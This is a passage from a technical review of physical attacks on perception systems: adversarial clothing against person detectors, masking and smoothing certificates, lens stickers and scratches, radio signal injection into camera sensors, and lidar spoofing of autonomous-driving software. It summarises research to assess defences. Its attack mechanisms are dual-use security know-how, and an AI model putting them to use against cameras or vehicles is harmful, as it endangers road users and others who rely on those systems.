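AdvTexture patterns have to repeat, and AdvCaT patterns have to look like camouflage. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped both requirements and optimised every point of the outfit, constrained only by a penalty that keeps the pattern smooth. This cut the noise-trained Faster R-CNN's AP to 6.0%, compared with 30% to 40% against the two older patterns. They did not test PBCAT, so its scores of 60.2% and 56.4% apply only to two restricted kinds of clothing and may be much too high for clothing in general.

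Zhang, Hu and colleagues then optimised one pattern against three versions of the detector at once, printed it, and had it made into a shirt and trousers. They filmed two people turning in a circle and counted an attack as successful in a frame if the detector drew no confident, well-placed box around the person. The outfit hid its wearers from the undefended detector in 96% of frames and from nine defended ones in 65% to 98%, depending on the defence. Noise training was the strongest defence.

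Clothes designed against the undefended detector hid people from the noise-trained one in only 5% of frames, but the figure rose to 77% when the attacker designed them against the noise-trained detector itself. This weakens PBCAT's own real-world test, in which the PBCAT-trained detector found people in most frames of four videos of AdvTexture and AdvCaT outfits. On similar videos, Zhang, Chang and colleagues found that noise training alone gave an AP of 99% to 100%, because the clothes had targeted an undefended detector. Such videos therefore can't show whether PBCAT improves on noise training alone.

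Three other papers from 2026 give more reasons for caution. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* describes clothes that fool detectors combining ordinary and thermal cameras. The clothes still succeeded at least 70% of the time against each of eight defences, including adversarial training. *LipSSD* points out that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a single attack goal, perturbation limit and loss, so it may not work against unfamiliar attacks. *AdROD* reports that, in driving scenes, a detector trained on the wrong class of object and the wrong type of patch did noticeably worse than one trained on the right class.

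No independent group appears to have replicated PBCAT. Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-wrote the papers on PBCAT, both clothing attacks, the wavelet defence and the outfit that beat nine defences. Most of the evidence therefore comes from one group, though it has also published the strongest evidence against noise training. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the main outside benchmark, covers 11 patch defences but does not cover adversarial training or clothing.

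PBCAT has also not been tested on adversarial patches in noisy images, although its training examples look much like that. The noise need not come from the attacker. *The Unseen Adversaries* found that patches made for other models lowered an ordinary Faster R-CNN's AP, averaged over many object classes, only from 36.9% to 33.6%. The patches and natural image noise together lowered it to 20.9%.

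## Masking out a patch: a guarantee that depends on patch size

Training made person detectors more robust to adversarial clothing, but their scores fell when researchers designed better clothes. A certificate avoids this weakness because it holds for every patch the threat model allows, including ones nobody has designed yet. PatchCleanser, the defence with 62.1% certified robust accuracy on ImageNet, gets its certificate by masking parts of the image. If a mask hides the whole patch, what the attacker drew there can't affect the prediction made from that masked image.

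The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so they try masks all over the image to ensure that one of them hides it. But the attacker can still influence the classifier's answer under all the other masks, and the defender can't tell which masked copy is clean.

### Two rounds of masks

Xiang and colleagues place a set of square masks so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides all of it. They usually use 36 masks, with six positions along each side of the image. The defence then works as follows:

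1. Classify the image 36 times, each time with a different mask.
2. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Keep that mask in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classify again. If the label never changes, return it.
4. If no minority label passes this test, return the most common label.

PatchCleanser certifies a test image if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. With 36 masks there are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 pairs. If all 666 answers are correct, no permitted patch can change the final label, for these reasons:

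- One of the masks, call it M, hides the whole patch. The attacker changed nothing outside the patch, so the attacked image under M is identical to the clean image under M, and the classifier labels it correctly. The correct label therefore always appears in the first round, and if all 36 labels agree, they are correct.
- A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round. One of the second masks is M, and adding it leaves the clean image under two masks. The classifier labels that correctly, so the label changes and the wrong one fails.
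- If the correct label is in the minority, it passes. M produced it, and adding any second mask to M again leaves the clean image under two masks, so the label stays correct.
- The defence therefore reaches step 4 only when the correct label is also the most common one.

The proof requires that every pixel outside the patch is unchanged and that the masks are large enough. It holds regardless of what the patch contains or what the attacker knows.

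### How large the masks have to be

For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions per side, Xiang and colleagues set

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where s is the distance between neighbouring masks, m is the width of each mask, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six positions, s = ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. Counting from zero, the masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last moved back to fit. The first mask hides any patch that starts between pixels 0 and 32, the second covers starting points from 33, and the last covers those up to 192, the furthest at which the patch still fits. The masks therefore cover every possible starting point, with no overlap between the starting points covered by the first five. Each mask hides 8% of the image.

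For a 112-pixel patch, s = ⌈113/6⌉ = 19 and m = 130, so one mask hides 34% of the image. The classifier still has to identify the object correctly when two of these masks, in opposite corners, hide 65% of the image.

The table gives the certified robust accuracy of PatchCleanser on ImageNet with a vision transformer, along with the mask sizes that follow from the formula:

| Patch, as a share of the image | Patch width | Mask width | Share hidden by one mask | Certified robust accuracy |
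|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 22 pixels | about 55 | 6% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 32 | 64 | 8% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 39 | 69 | 9% | 59.0% |
| 8% | 64 | 90 | 16% | 46.1% |
| 25% | 112 | 130 | 34% | 20.5% |

Accuracy on clean images hardly changes over this range, even though the guarantee shrinks by two-thirds. It is 84.8% for the undefended network, 83.9% with masks for a 2% patch, and still above 80% with masks for a 112-pixel patch.

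Clean accuracy collapses later, falling to 0.1% with masks for a 192-pixel patch, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. When the patch can fill the image, the formula gives m = 224 and every mask hides the whole image. The classifier then sees a blank picture and always returns the same label, so the certificate covers only images with that label. This constant answer is also optimal under complete takeover.

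### More patches and other shapes

Two patches are harder to defend against than one patch of the same total area. The defender needs pairs of masks in the first round to hide both patches, and can certify an image only if the classifier is correct under every combination of four masks. With 36 masks, there are 82,251 such combinations, compared with 666 for a single patch. On 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% against two patches that each covered 1% of the image, and 63.2% against a single patch that covered 2%.

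The guarantee also assumes a square patch. A rectangle with 1% of the pixels can be a thin strip across the whole picture, and masks sized for a square of the same area do not hide it. Xiang and colleagues showed that six rectangles, from 5 × 224 to 224 × 5 pixels, can cover every rectangle of this area, and they generated masks for all six. Certified robust accuracy fell from 68.2% against a 1% square to 49.8% against any 1% rectangle.

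### When the defender gets the size wrong

Suppose the defender has prepared for a 32-pixel patch and the attacker uses a 33-pixel one that covers pixels 32 to 64. The first mask ends at pixel 63 and misses the patch's last column. The second mask starts at pixel 33 and misses the first column. No mask hides the whole patch, so M doesn't exist and the proof fails at its first step.

The defence may still give the right answer, since the attacker controls few pixels in a strip one pixel wide. But the certificate no longer covers the attack, and the more the patch size was underestimated, the more of the patch the attacker can keep visible under every mask.

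Overestimating the patch does much less damage. Masks built for a 64-pixel patch also hide every 32-pixel one, so they guarantee at least 46.1% accuracy against it. A defender unsure of the size can therefore double the assumed width and lose 16 points. That seems an acceptable loss for a sticker, but adversarial clothing may cover most of the object, and masking it may leave too little visible to classify.

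### Traffic signs

The masks in these examples hide much more of the image than the patch does, and the effect of this depends on where the useful part of the image is. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of PatchCleanser on 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The patch covered 2.4% of the image and each mask about 8%, much as in the ImageNet tests. With normally trained networks, the defence certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the signs.

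Many parts of a photograph can identify a dog, but only the few digits in the middle of a sign identify its speed limit. On the smaller of two networks, a mask at the edge caused errors about 3% of the time, while each of the four central masks caused errors 50% to 59% of the time. None of the 651 speed-limit images passed, because the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks, choosing central masks more often. This raised certified robust accuracy to 53.5% on the smaller network and 60.0% on the larger. Training with any kind of mask might have produced some of that gain. Xiang and colleagues had already trained their ImageNet networks on images with two random squares blanked out, but Saxena and colleagues did not test that simpler method on signs.

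They also attacked the signs with real patches. On the larger network with normal training, adding PatchCleanser reduced accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 74.6%, because the network misread the masked signs. After mask training, the defence raised it from 80.7% to 85.7%. These patches targeted the undefended network, so an attack designed for the whole defence could lower accuracy further, but not below the certified 60.0%.

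### Better training and faster masks

Better training has also improved the ImageNet results. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) noticed that networks trained with random masks still failed on some pictures where enough of the object was visible, so they trained on nearly the worst pair of masks for each picture. Their method finds the single mask that raises the loss most, then searches for the worst second mask to add to it, which takes 71 classifications instead of 666. This training raised certified robust accuracy against a 3% patch from 58.1% to 62.3%.

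In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported a much higher figure, 75.5% against a 2% patch, with only one round of masks. They place the masks so that exactly k of them hide the patch, wherever it is. If the masked images get different labels, the defence returns a label that appears exactly k times, or the most common label if no label does.

The paper proves that enough masks hide the patch, but that alone does not make the final label safe. The attacker influences every masked copy that still shows the patch, and could leave the correct label unchanged in one of them. The correct label would then appear k + 1 times, the rule would fall back on the most common label, and that label could be wrong. Without a proof that rules this out, the 75.5% should not count as a certificate. Lyu and colleagues quote 64.9% against a 2% patch for a version of Saha and colleagues' method, which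 keeps PatchCleanser's proof. That is a modest improvement on 62.1%.

Speed has improved more. On the original paper's hardware, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image. With fewer and larger masks it took 79 milliseconds, but certified robust accuracy fell to 44.3%. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimated that strong patch certificates usually require 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended network, and they reduced this by masking inside the network.

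The first layers of their network run only once, and each of their outputs depends on a small part of the image. If each output sees r pixels across and neighbouring outputs are d pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can affect at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / d⌉

outputs along each side. For example, with r = 33 and d = 16 there are 14 outputs per side, of which a 32-pixel patch can affect 4 and a 112-pixel patch 9. The defence masks the affected outputs and repeats only the remaining layers. The fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended network and have certified robust accuracy more than 18 points above that of earlier fast defences. The guarantee still depends on the width of the patch, which now determines how many outputs the masks must hide.

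*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) found that certified accuracy fell almost linearly as the patch grew, with 29.9% to 57.3% of images still certified against a 96-pixel patch. The paper counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the k most likely ones, which, when k is more than one, is easier to meet than requiring the true label to rank first.

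*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ObjectSeeker, which defends object detectors against patches that make them miss an object. It chooses its masks without knowing the patch's shape, size or location. Its certified robustness was 10 to 40 percentage points higher than earlier methods achieved, and it lost about one point on clean images. But the certificate for each object still applies to a stated set of patches, so the defender has to choose a patch size to make any security claim.

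### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

All the certified accuracies above are for clean test images with known labels. They show how often the defence would survive an attack, but a car's computer doesn't have the true label for a new image.

One workaround is to replace the true label with the classifier's own answer on the unmasked image. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that this check always fails on a successfully attacked version of a certified image. The classifier gives the attacker's label on the unmasked image but the correct label when a mask hides the patch. Because of this disagreement, the defence recovers the correct label but cannot certify it.

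MRCert uses up to four masks at once to distinguish clean images from images with one patch. In tests on 500 ImageNet images attacked with a 32-pixel patch, it returned a correct and certified label for 24.8%, while PatchCURE certified none. On clean images, MRCert certified 39.5% against such a patch, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE. For 15.6% of clean images, MRCert also guaranteed that any patched version would receive a certificate. This stronger guarantee requires the model to classify the image correctly under every combination of four masks, which is the same condition PatchCleanser uses for two patches.

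The guarantee also assumes that the image has at most one patch. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor a rival method that combines predictions from small parts of the image could certify any ImageNet image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels, which together cover 9% of the image.

A defence can also raise an alarm instead of recovering the label. Xiang and colleagues tested Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence that does this, and it reached up to 74.3% certified accuracy against a 2% patch. At the setting where its clean accuracy roughly matched PatchCleanser's, its certified accuracy did too, at about 60%. An attacker can set off the alarm at will, which is a problem for a car with no human driver to take over.

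### The counterpart for small changes to the whole image

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, has a certificate based on distance instead of patch size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the answer, where

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

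Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most frequent label, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. In practice, the defender estimates only p_A and assumes that all remaining probability belongs to the runner-up, which gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

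When the attacker changes the image by δ, all its noisy copies shift by δ too. The shift does the most harm if the boundary between the correct label and the wrong one is flat and at right angles to δ. The probability of the correct label then falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the change. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius cannot be improved without knowing more about the classifier. For any larger change, there is a classifier with the same probabilities that the change would fool. The set of changes that smoothing certifies is therefore exactly a ball in straight-line distance.

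Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accept a 0.1% chance of error per image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, this shows only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. With σ = 1, the largest provable radius is therefore Φ⁻¹(0.99993), or about 3.8. The radius grows very slowly with more samples, and proving a radius of 4 would take about 218,000 copies and a radius of 5 about 24 million.

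Replacing one colour pixel can move the image by up to √3, or 1.73, because each of its three values can change by up to 1. Replacing four pixels can move it by up to 3.46, and replacing five by up to 3.87. A radius of 3.8 therefore covers any change to any four pixels, including a 2 × 2 patch. The 32 × 32 patch that PatchCleanser handles can move the image by up to 55.4.

The radius is also small compared with the noise used in whole-scene attacks. On an image of this size, noise of 2/255 on every value has an ℓ2 size of up to 3.0, which the largest radius covers. Noise of 4/255 can reach 6.1, which exceeds that radius, and researchers often test defences at 8/255.

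Few images reach even this radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported these results, choosing the best of several noise strengths for each radius:

| Certified radius (ℓ2) | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. Later methods ease this trade-off by using a diffusion model to remove most of the noise before classification. The diffusion model introduces errors of its own. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on the errors that most disrupted its predictions, and reported the best certified ℓ2 accuracy so far on ImageNet. A better classifier increases the number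 of images with a useful radius, but it cannot raise the limit of 3.81σ, which comes from the number of samples.

The sampling also takes a lot of compute. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, and proposes training a second network to predict the result. Zhou and colleagues report 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser on the same images, though on different hardware.

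### Each certificate against the other attacker

If an attacker adds noise to every pixel, none of PatchCleanser's masks hides all of the noise, so M doesn't exist. The proof needs untouched pixels around the patch, so the certificate doesn't cover even a change of 1/255 per pixel, though such a change may rarely alter the label.

Unlike masking, smoothing allows changes across the whole picture, but only if their total size is small, and a full-strength patch exceeds that limit. Reaching a radius of 55.4 with 100,000 samples would require noise with a σ of about 14.5, more than 14 times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise anything through it. Keeping σ at 1 would require roughly 10⁶⁷⁰ samples. The smoothed networks that Wu and colleagues attacked with glasses and stickers therefore had no guarantee against those attacks, regardless of how many signs they classified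 correctly.

In principle, using a smoothed classifier inside PatchCleanser would combine the two proofs and cover an attacker who places a patch and also adds faint noise everywhere else. If smoothing certifies every two-mask prediction to a radius r, and the noise is smaller than r, then M hides the patch, the rest of the image differs from the clean one by less than r, and the rest of the masking proof still holds. But each image would need 666 smoothing certificates, which would take about 20 hours at Cohen and colleagues' 110 seconds each, and r could be no larger than the smallest radius certified for any masked copy.

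## Stickers on the lens and radio interference in the image sensor

Someone who tampers with the camera itself may satisfy neither certificate's conditions. A mark on the lens can greatly change every picture the camera takes, and a radio signal in the sensor's circuits can greatly change a whole frame. Most of these attackers choose only a few numbers, and the optics, the electronics and the scene determine the rest. They therefore have less control over individual pixels than a complete takeover would give them, even though their changes can extend about as far.

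### Six dots on a lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, covered a lens with a transparent sticker carrying a few small printed dots. A lens can't focus on something so close, so each opaque dot shows up in the picture as a large translucent smudge. They model one smudge as a blend of the original pixel value x and the dot's colour γ:

x′ = (1 − α)·x + α·γ, where α = α_max · exp( −(d²/r²)^β )

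Here d is the pixel's distance from the centre of the dot, r is the dot's radius, α_max is its opacity at the centre, and β is how sharply it fades. Each dot has eight parameters: r, α_max, β, three numbers for colour and two for position. Six dots therefore have 48.

The printer and the lens determine most of the smudge's properties. To find out which smudges were possible, Li and colleagues printed a single dot, photographed the same scene with and without it, and adjusted their smudge model until the simulated smudge matched the real one. Repeating this for 50 dots gave them one shared radius, opacity and fade, and a formula for how printed colours look through the lens. They then kept the ten colours that most often caused errors when a dot was placed at random.

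That leaves two coordinates and a colour for each dot. A six-dot sticker therefore has 18 free parameters, compared with 150,528 for a digital attack on an image of the same size. The sticker also can't produce fine detail, because below a certain size, shrinking a printed dot makes its smudge fainter rather than smaller.

The search optimises one dot at a time, trying every colour at 2,025 positions and keeping the best combination. It cycles through the dots until nothing improves, and gradient descent then fine-tunes the positions. The grid allows roughly 10^26 six-dot stickers, and the chosen sticker has to work on every frame. An attacker limited to noise of 8/255 has about 10^185,000 images to choose from and can choose a new one for each frame.

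It still worked about half the time. Li and colleagues filmed real objects through five stickers, from many angles and distances, and classified 1,000 frames for each:

| Object | Target label | Target | Correct | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Computer mouse | 54.8% | 27.1% | 18.1% |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 52.2% | 32.0% | 15.8% |
| Street sign | Guitar pick | 60.5% | 19.4% | 20.1% |
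| Street sign | Envelope | 52.5% | 22.2% | 25.3% |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 42.7% | 33.0% | 24.3% |

The researchers give no figures for the same videos without a sticker, so some of the lost accuracy may come from awkward camera angles. The target labels are better evidence that the sticker caused errors. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the classifier never called a keyboard a mouse or a street sign a guitar pick. After the researchers added simulated dots, it did so 36% and 34% of the time, respectively. The rates were higher on video, possibly because each video shows one object, whereas the photographs show many different keyboards and street signs.

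The simulations also give an idea of how much the physical limits weaken the attack. When radius, opacity and colour were unrestricted, the dots caused street signs to be classified as "projector" 83% of the time, but some dots were nearly opaque and in unprintable colours. Even a single realistic dot caused 27.9% of keyboards to be classified as "mouse", and ten dots raised this to 49.6%.

### Scratches that show under headlights

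*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler attack, SLASH, which consists of two straight scratches on the lens or its protective cover. The attacker chooses only four numbers, an angle and an offset from the centre for each scratch. When a small bright light such as a headlight shines through the scratched area, the scratch scatters it into a streak centred on the point of the scratch's line nearest the light in the image. Without a bright light, the picture looks normal.

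He and colleagues targeted programs that estimate distance from a single image, which depend on cues such as edges, shading and contrast. For each short driving sequence, they tested 100 pairs of scratches in simulation and kept the pair that shifted a chosen vehicle's estimated distance most in the direction they wanted. At night, the best results made vehicles appear 32% closer on one model and 36% farther away on another. Random scratches shifted the average by less than 8%, though shifts in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out. Programs that detect vehicles as 3D boxes were harder to fool, with shifts of 8.5% at most.

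An attacker has to make the scratches before knowing which cars the camera will record. On new scenes and vehicles at similar distances and angles, the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect, depending on the model, the lighting and the direction of the shift. An attacker could easily end up at the low end of that range.

The effect also appeared on real cameras. He and colleagues placed a scratched cover on one camera and a clean one on a second camera next to it, then filmed an approaching car. In the strongest case, the car's estimated distance was 20 metres from the clean view and about 26 from the scratched one. With the same scratched cover and the car's lights off, the average shift was 0.1% on one model and −1.6% on the other. They also scratched the cover of one lens of a commercial stereo camera, which compares two views to measure distance. Although the other lens was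 clean, the camera measured a solid surface at about 2 metres where the real one was at 21 metres.

### Interference after the light is captured

A radio attack leaves the lens alone. An image sensor first turns light into electric charge and then measures the charge, and the wiring in between can pick up radio waves as an antenna does. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, describe the result as

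measured brightness = g · (C_light + C_injected)

where g is the camera's amplification. The electronics cannot tell the two charges apart.

In a CCD (charge-coupled device), a type of sensor common in science and industry, the charge from every pixel passes through a single measuring unit, one pixel after another. A signal that changes at the same rate can therefore brighten individual pixels anywhere in the frame. This looks like complete control, but Köhler and colleagues list several things the attacker cannot do:

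- The injected charge only adds, so it cannot darken a pixel or brighten one that is already at its maximum.
- Without access to the camera's output, the attacker doesn't know when a frame begins, so the pattern lands in an unpredictable place and may run over into the next frame.
- Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, and without that timing the attacker cannot pick a colour.

Researchers used radio interference to put a conference banner into a picture clearly enough for Google's image-recognition service to read the text, but the scene was dark and the amplification was at its highest. Under simulated indoor lighting, they injected random noise, which needs no aiming. At one camera setting, software could then read a barcode in only 1% of frames, compared with over 99% of well-exposed frames normally. Longer exposures weakened the attack.

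In *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) overcame some of these limits. They injected grey and coloured images into 15 commercial CCD cameras in normal light, including fires and QR codes that computer-vision systems detected as real. The false pattern is added to the real scene rather than replacing it. Even so, since 2021 attackers who can alter pixels on this type of sensor have come much closer to being able to choose what those pixels show.

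### Lost rows and coloured bands

Most cameras now use CMOS sensors, in which every pixel has its own measuring unit. Köhler and colleagues found that their interference had no effect on two CMOS sensors, but they left open whether other kinds might work. In *GlitchHiker* (2023), Jiang, Ji and colleagues instead attacked the transmission of the image. On eight camera systems, they produced glitches whose position, width and number they could choose.

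*A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) explains how such glitches arise. The sensor sends the picture row by row. If interference corrupts a row, the receiver discards it and moves the following rows up. Rows of green and red pixels alternate with rows of blue and green ones, so after a missing row the software assigns the wrong colours to the rows below. A second missing row restores the order. The result is a purple strip between the two missing rows, across the full width of the picture. The attacker can influence where a strip starts and ends, but the strip still shows the real scene in the wrong colours.

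The simulation deletes rows from an unprocessed image and then reconstructs the colours. When it deleted the same rows that a real attack had lost, its output had a similarity of about 0.9 to the real unprocessed image, where 1 means identical. Two unattacked shots of the same scene also scored about 0.9, and deleting random rows gave 0.5. The simulation reproduces the damage but does not predict which rows a given signal will destroy.

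With the simulation, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues could test many programs without a transmitter. They put between 1 and 20 strips at random positions in standard test images and ran three models on each task:

| Task | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| Image classification | 16% to 31% |
| Face recognition | 6% to 22% |
| Distance estimation | 0% to 1% |
| Object detection | 19% to 51% |
| Outlining objects | 10% to 53% |

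They warn that their scoring method may hide some of the damage to distance estimates. Nobody optimised the strips against these models, so an optimised attack could do more damage.

Interference can also colour a CMOS image without any loss of rows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, produced translucent red, green and blue bands over the scene and could vary their spacing. They think the signal acts directly on the pixel values, but have not established how. In 93 street scenes, four versions of the YOLO detector found 71% to 77% of the labelled objects without the attack and 51% to 61% with it. The attack had little effect on two other detectors, with Faster R-CNN falling from 74% to 73% and DETR from 75% to 70%.

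The purple strips had the opposite effect, roughly halving the average precision of Faster R-CNN and DETR but lowering a YOLO model's by only 17%. The two studies used different images and model versions, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, resistance to one disturbance of the whole frame seems to predict resistance to another poorly, much as Kang and colleagues found for digital attacks.

### An alarm made of covered pixels

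Many sensors have a few columns of pixels that sit behind an opaque shield and never appear in the picture. The camera uses these pixels to calibrate black, and interference disturbs them too. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to detect attacks. Their values barely vary in normal use, whatever the scene, so the system reports an attack when their standard deviation exceeds a threshold.

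On four CMOS sensors, the equal error rate was between 0.9% and 4.2%. This is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed attacks are equally common. Manufacturers rarely give users access to the shielded pixels, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues imitated them by covering ordinary pixels with opaque material. They ran all the tests in a laboratory.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues calculate that, for a sensor with a 2.7% error rate, an attacker would go undetected for 30 frames in a row with a probability of 0.027³⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. This assumes that each frame is an independent trial. An attack weak enough to go undetected once will probably go undetected again under the same conditions, so the true probability could be far higher. At 30 frames a second, the same error rate would also cause nearly one false alarm a second, although requiring several frames to agree would remove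 many of them. The team varied the attack conditions widely but did not optimise an attack to evade the alarm.

The alarm relies on the attacker being unable to keep the interference off the covered pixels. It would miss a finished video fed into the software, which leaves those pixels undisturbed, and it would miss a sticker or a scratch, because no light reaches them. The method also remains untested on CCD sensors, where interference can target individual pixels. For those, Köhler and colleagues suggest occasionally taking a frame with almost no exposure, at unpredictable moments, and checking that it is dark. They did not test this. The camera would lose a frame each time, and the check could fail in bright daylight.

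### Masks, noise training and training on the attack

Masking offers little protection against these changes. Rainbow bands cross the whole frame, and a mask large enough to hide six scattered smudges would hide much of the picture. PatchCleanser can use long, thin masks, which could cover a single purple strip, but the two lost rows also move everything below the strip up by two rows. The pixels outside the mask then differ from the originals, so the proof fails, even if the shift would barely affect the classifier's output. A streak from a scratch is the most patch-like of these changes, but it lies over the vehicle whose distance the system has to estimate.

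Training on faint noise prepares a network for finer and weaker changes than those caused by lens stickers or sensor interference. Li and colleagues illustrate their model with smudges of 30% opacity and a radius of 40 pixels. One such smudge can change a pixel by up to 77/255, almost ten times the usual noise limit of 8/255. The straight-line distance between the original and smudged images can reach 26, compared with 12.2 for the noise and 3.8 for the largest radius that smoothing could certify with σ = 1. Noise training might still help somewhat, as it did against adversarial clothing, but the papers on stickers, scratches, CCD interference, lost rows and rainbow bands report no tests of noise training or masking.

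In theory, a lens sticker is easier to defend against than complete takeover. The scene still shows through a translucent smudge, so most of the information a classifier needs is still there. A sticker also leaves the same smudges in every frame, so a system that compared many frames might be able to find and subtract them. Li and colleagues did not test any defences.

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues trained three object detectors on the attack itself, using 700 images with simulated strips. DETR's average precision under attack rose from 25% to 36%, compared with 51% on clean images before training. YOLOX improved from 52% to 55%. Faster R-CNN improved from 29% to 34%, but extra training on clean images alone brought it to 32%. They tested only on simulated strips, so the benefit against a real transmitter is unknown.

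The same approach failed for scratches. He and colleagues trained a distance-estimation model on images with random scratches, then optimised new scratches against the trained model. At night, the new scratches made vehicles appear 33.5% closer, up from 32.4% before the training, or 20.2% farther away, down from 23.0%. The training also raised the model's average error on clean night images from 13.9% to 19.8%. Software that removes lens flare did little better at night. One program cut the 23.0% shift to 21.5%, and another cut it to 19.6% but also erased real headlights from the picture.

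## Lidar: from sixty false points to most of the field of view

Unlike a camera, a lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, so someone with another laser can send it false echoes. In 2019 an attacker could reliably place about 60 false points in one narrow part of the scan. By 2024 researchers could rewrite or erase nearly everything across 80 degrees. Lidar research therefore offers a rare record of which attacks and defences were possible at each stage as the attacker's control grew from a small patch towards the whole scene.

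### How false light adds and erases points

Light travels at a known speed c, so an echo that returns after a time t comes from a surface at distance

d = ct / 2

The lidar also records the direction of each pulse. A direction and a distance give one point in space, and many thousands of pulses give a point cloud. Spinning lidars scan the full circle around a vehicle, while solid-state ones typically cover about 120°. A point cloud is much like a picture in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a brightness. In this picture, a laser attacker is patch-limited, and the patch is a range of directions.

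To add a false point, an attacker has to send light that reaches the lidar while it is measuring the chosen direction, after a delay that matches the chosen distance. Older lidars fire in a fixed sequence, so an attacker who detects one pulse can predict the next ones. By default, many lidars keep only the strongest echo from each direction, so a false echo replaces the real one if it is stronger.

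Attackers can erase points in two ways. They can place false echoes so close to the lidar that the software discards them as errors, so the real points they replaced are lost. They can also flood the lidar with rapid pulses, which turns the measured distances into noise and doesn't require predicting the firing sequence.

### Sixty points and a weakness in the detector

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Zhou and colleagues could produce about 100 false points within a horizontal angle of 8°, about 60 of them reliably. They wanted Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, to report an obstacle about 5 metres ahead. They tested this by merging false points recorded indoors with point clouds from real roads.

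Apollo ignored the recorded points, even when the researchers moved them to 100 different angles. It also ignored 100 random shapes of 160 points each. The researchers then optimised the false points against Apollo's detector, with full access to it:

min over T ∈ A of L(X ⊕ T)

X is the real point cloud, T is the set of false points, and ⊕ merges the two. L is low when Apollo reports an obstacle. A is the set of patterns that the equipment could produce, and it limits the attack as the ℓ∞ ball or the patch set does in attacks on images. Optimisation alone succeeded about 30% of the time because it kept getting stuck. Trying many starting positions before optimising raised this to about 75%.

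A real car at that distance returns about 2,000 points and spans about 15°, yet 60 false points can be enough for a detector to report one. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, traced this to cars that are far away or partly hidden. These return few points, and detectors learn to recognise them anyway. The researchers moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars to a spot 5 to 8 metres ahead, with nothing in the way. All three detectors they tested still reported every car, and did the same with 100 distant cars. The detectors had not learned that a nearby car in plain view can't return so few points.

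An attacker can therefore copy the points of a partly hidden car and skip the optimisation. With more than 60 points, this worked over 80% of the time on all three detectors, without access to them. By contrast, 20 patterns optimised against Apollo never fooled the other two detectors.

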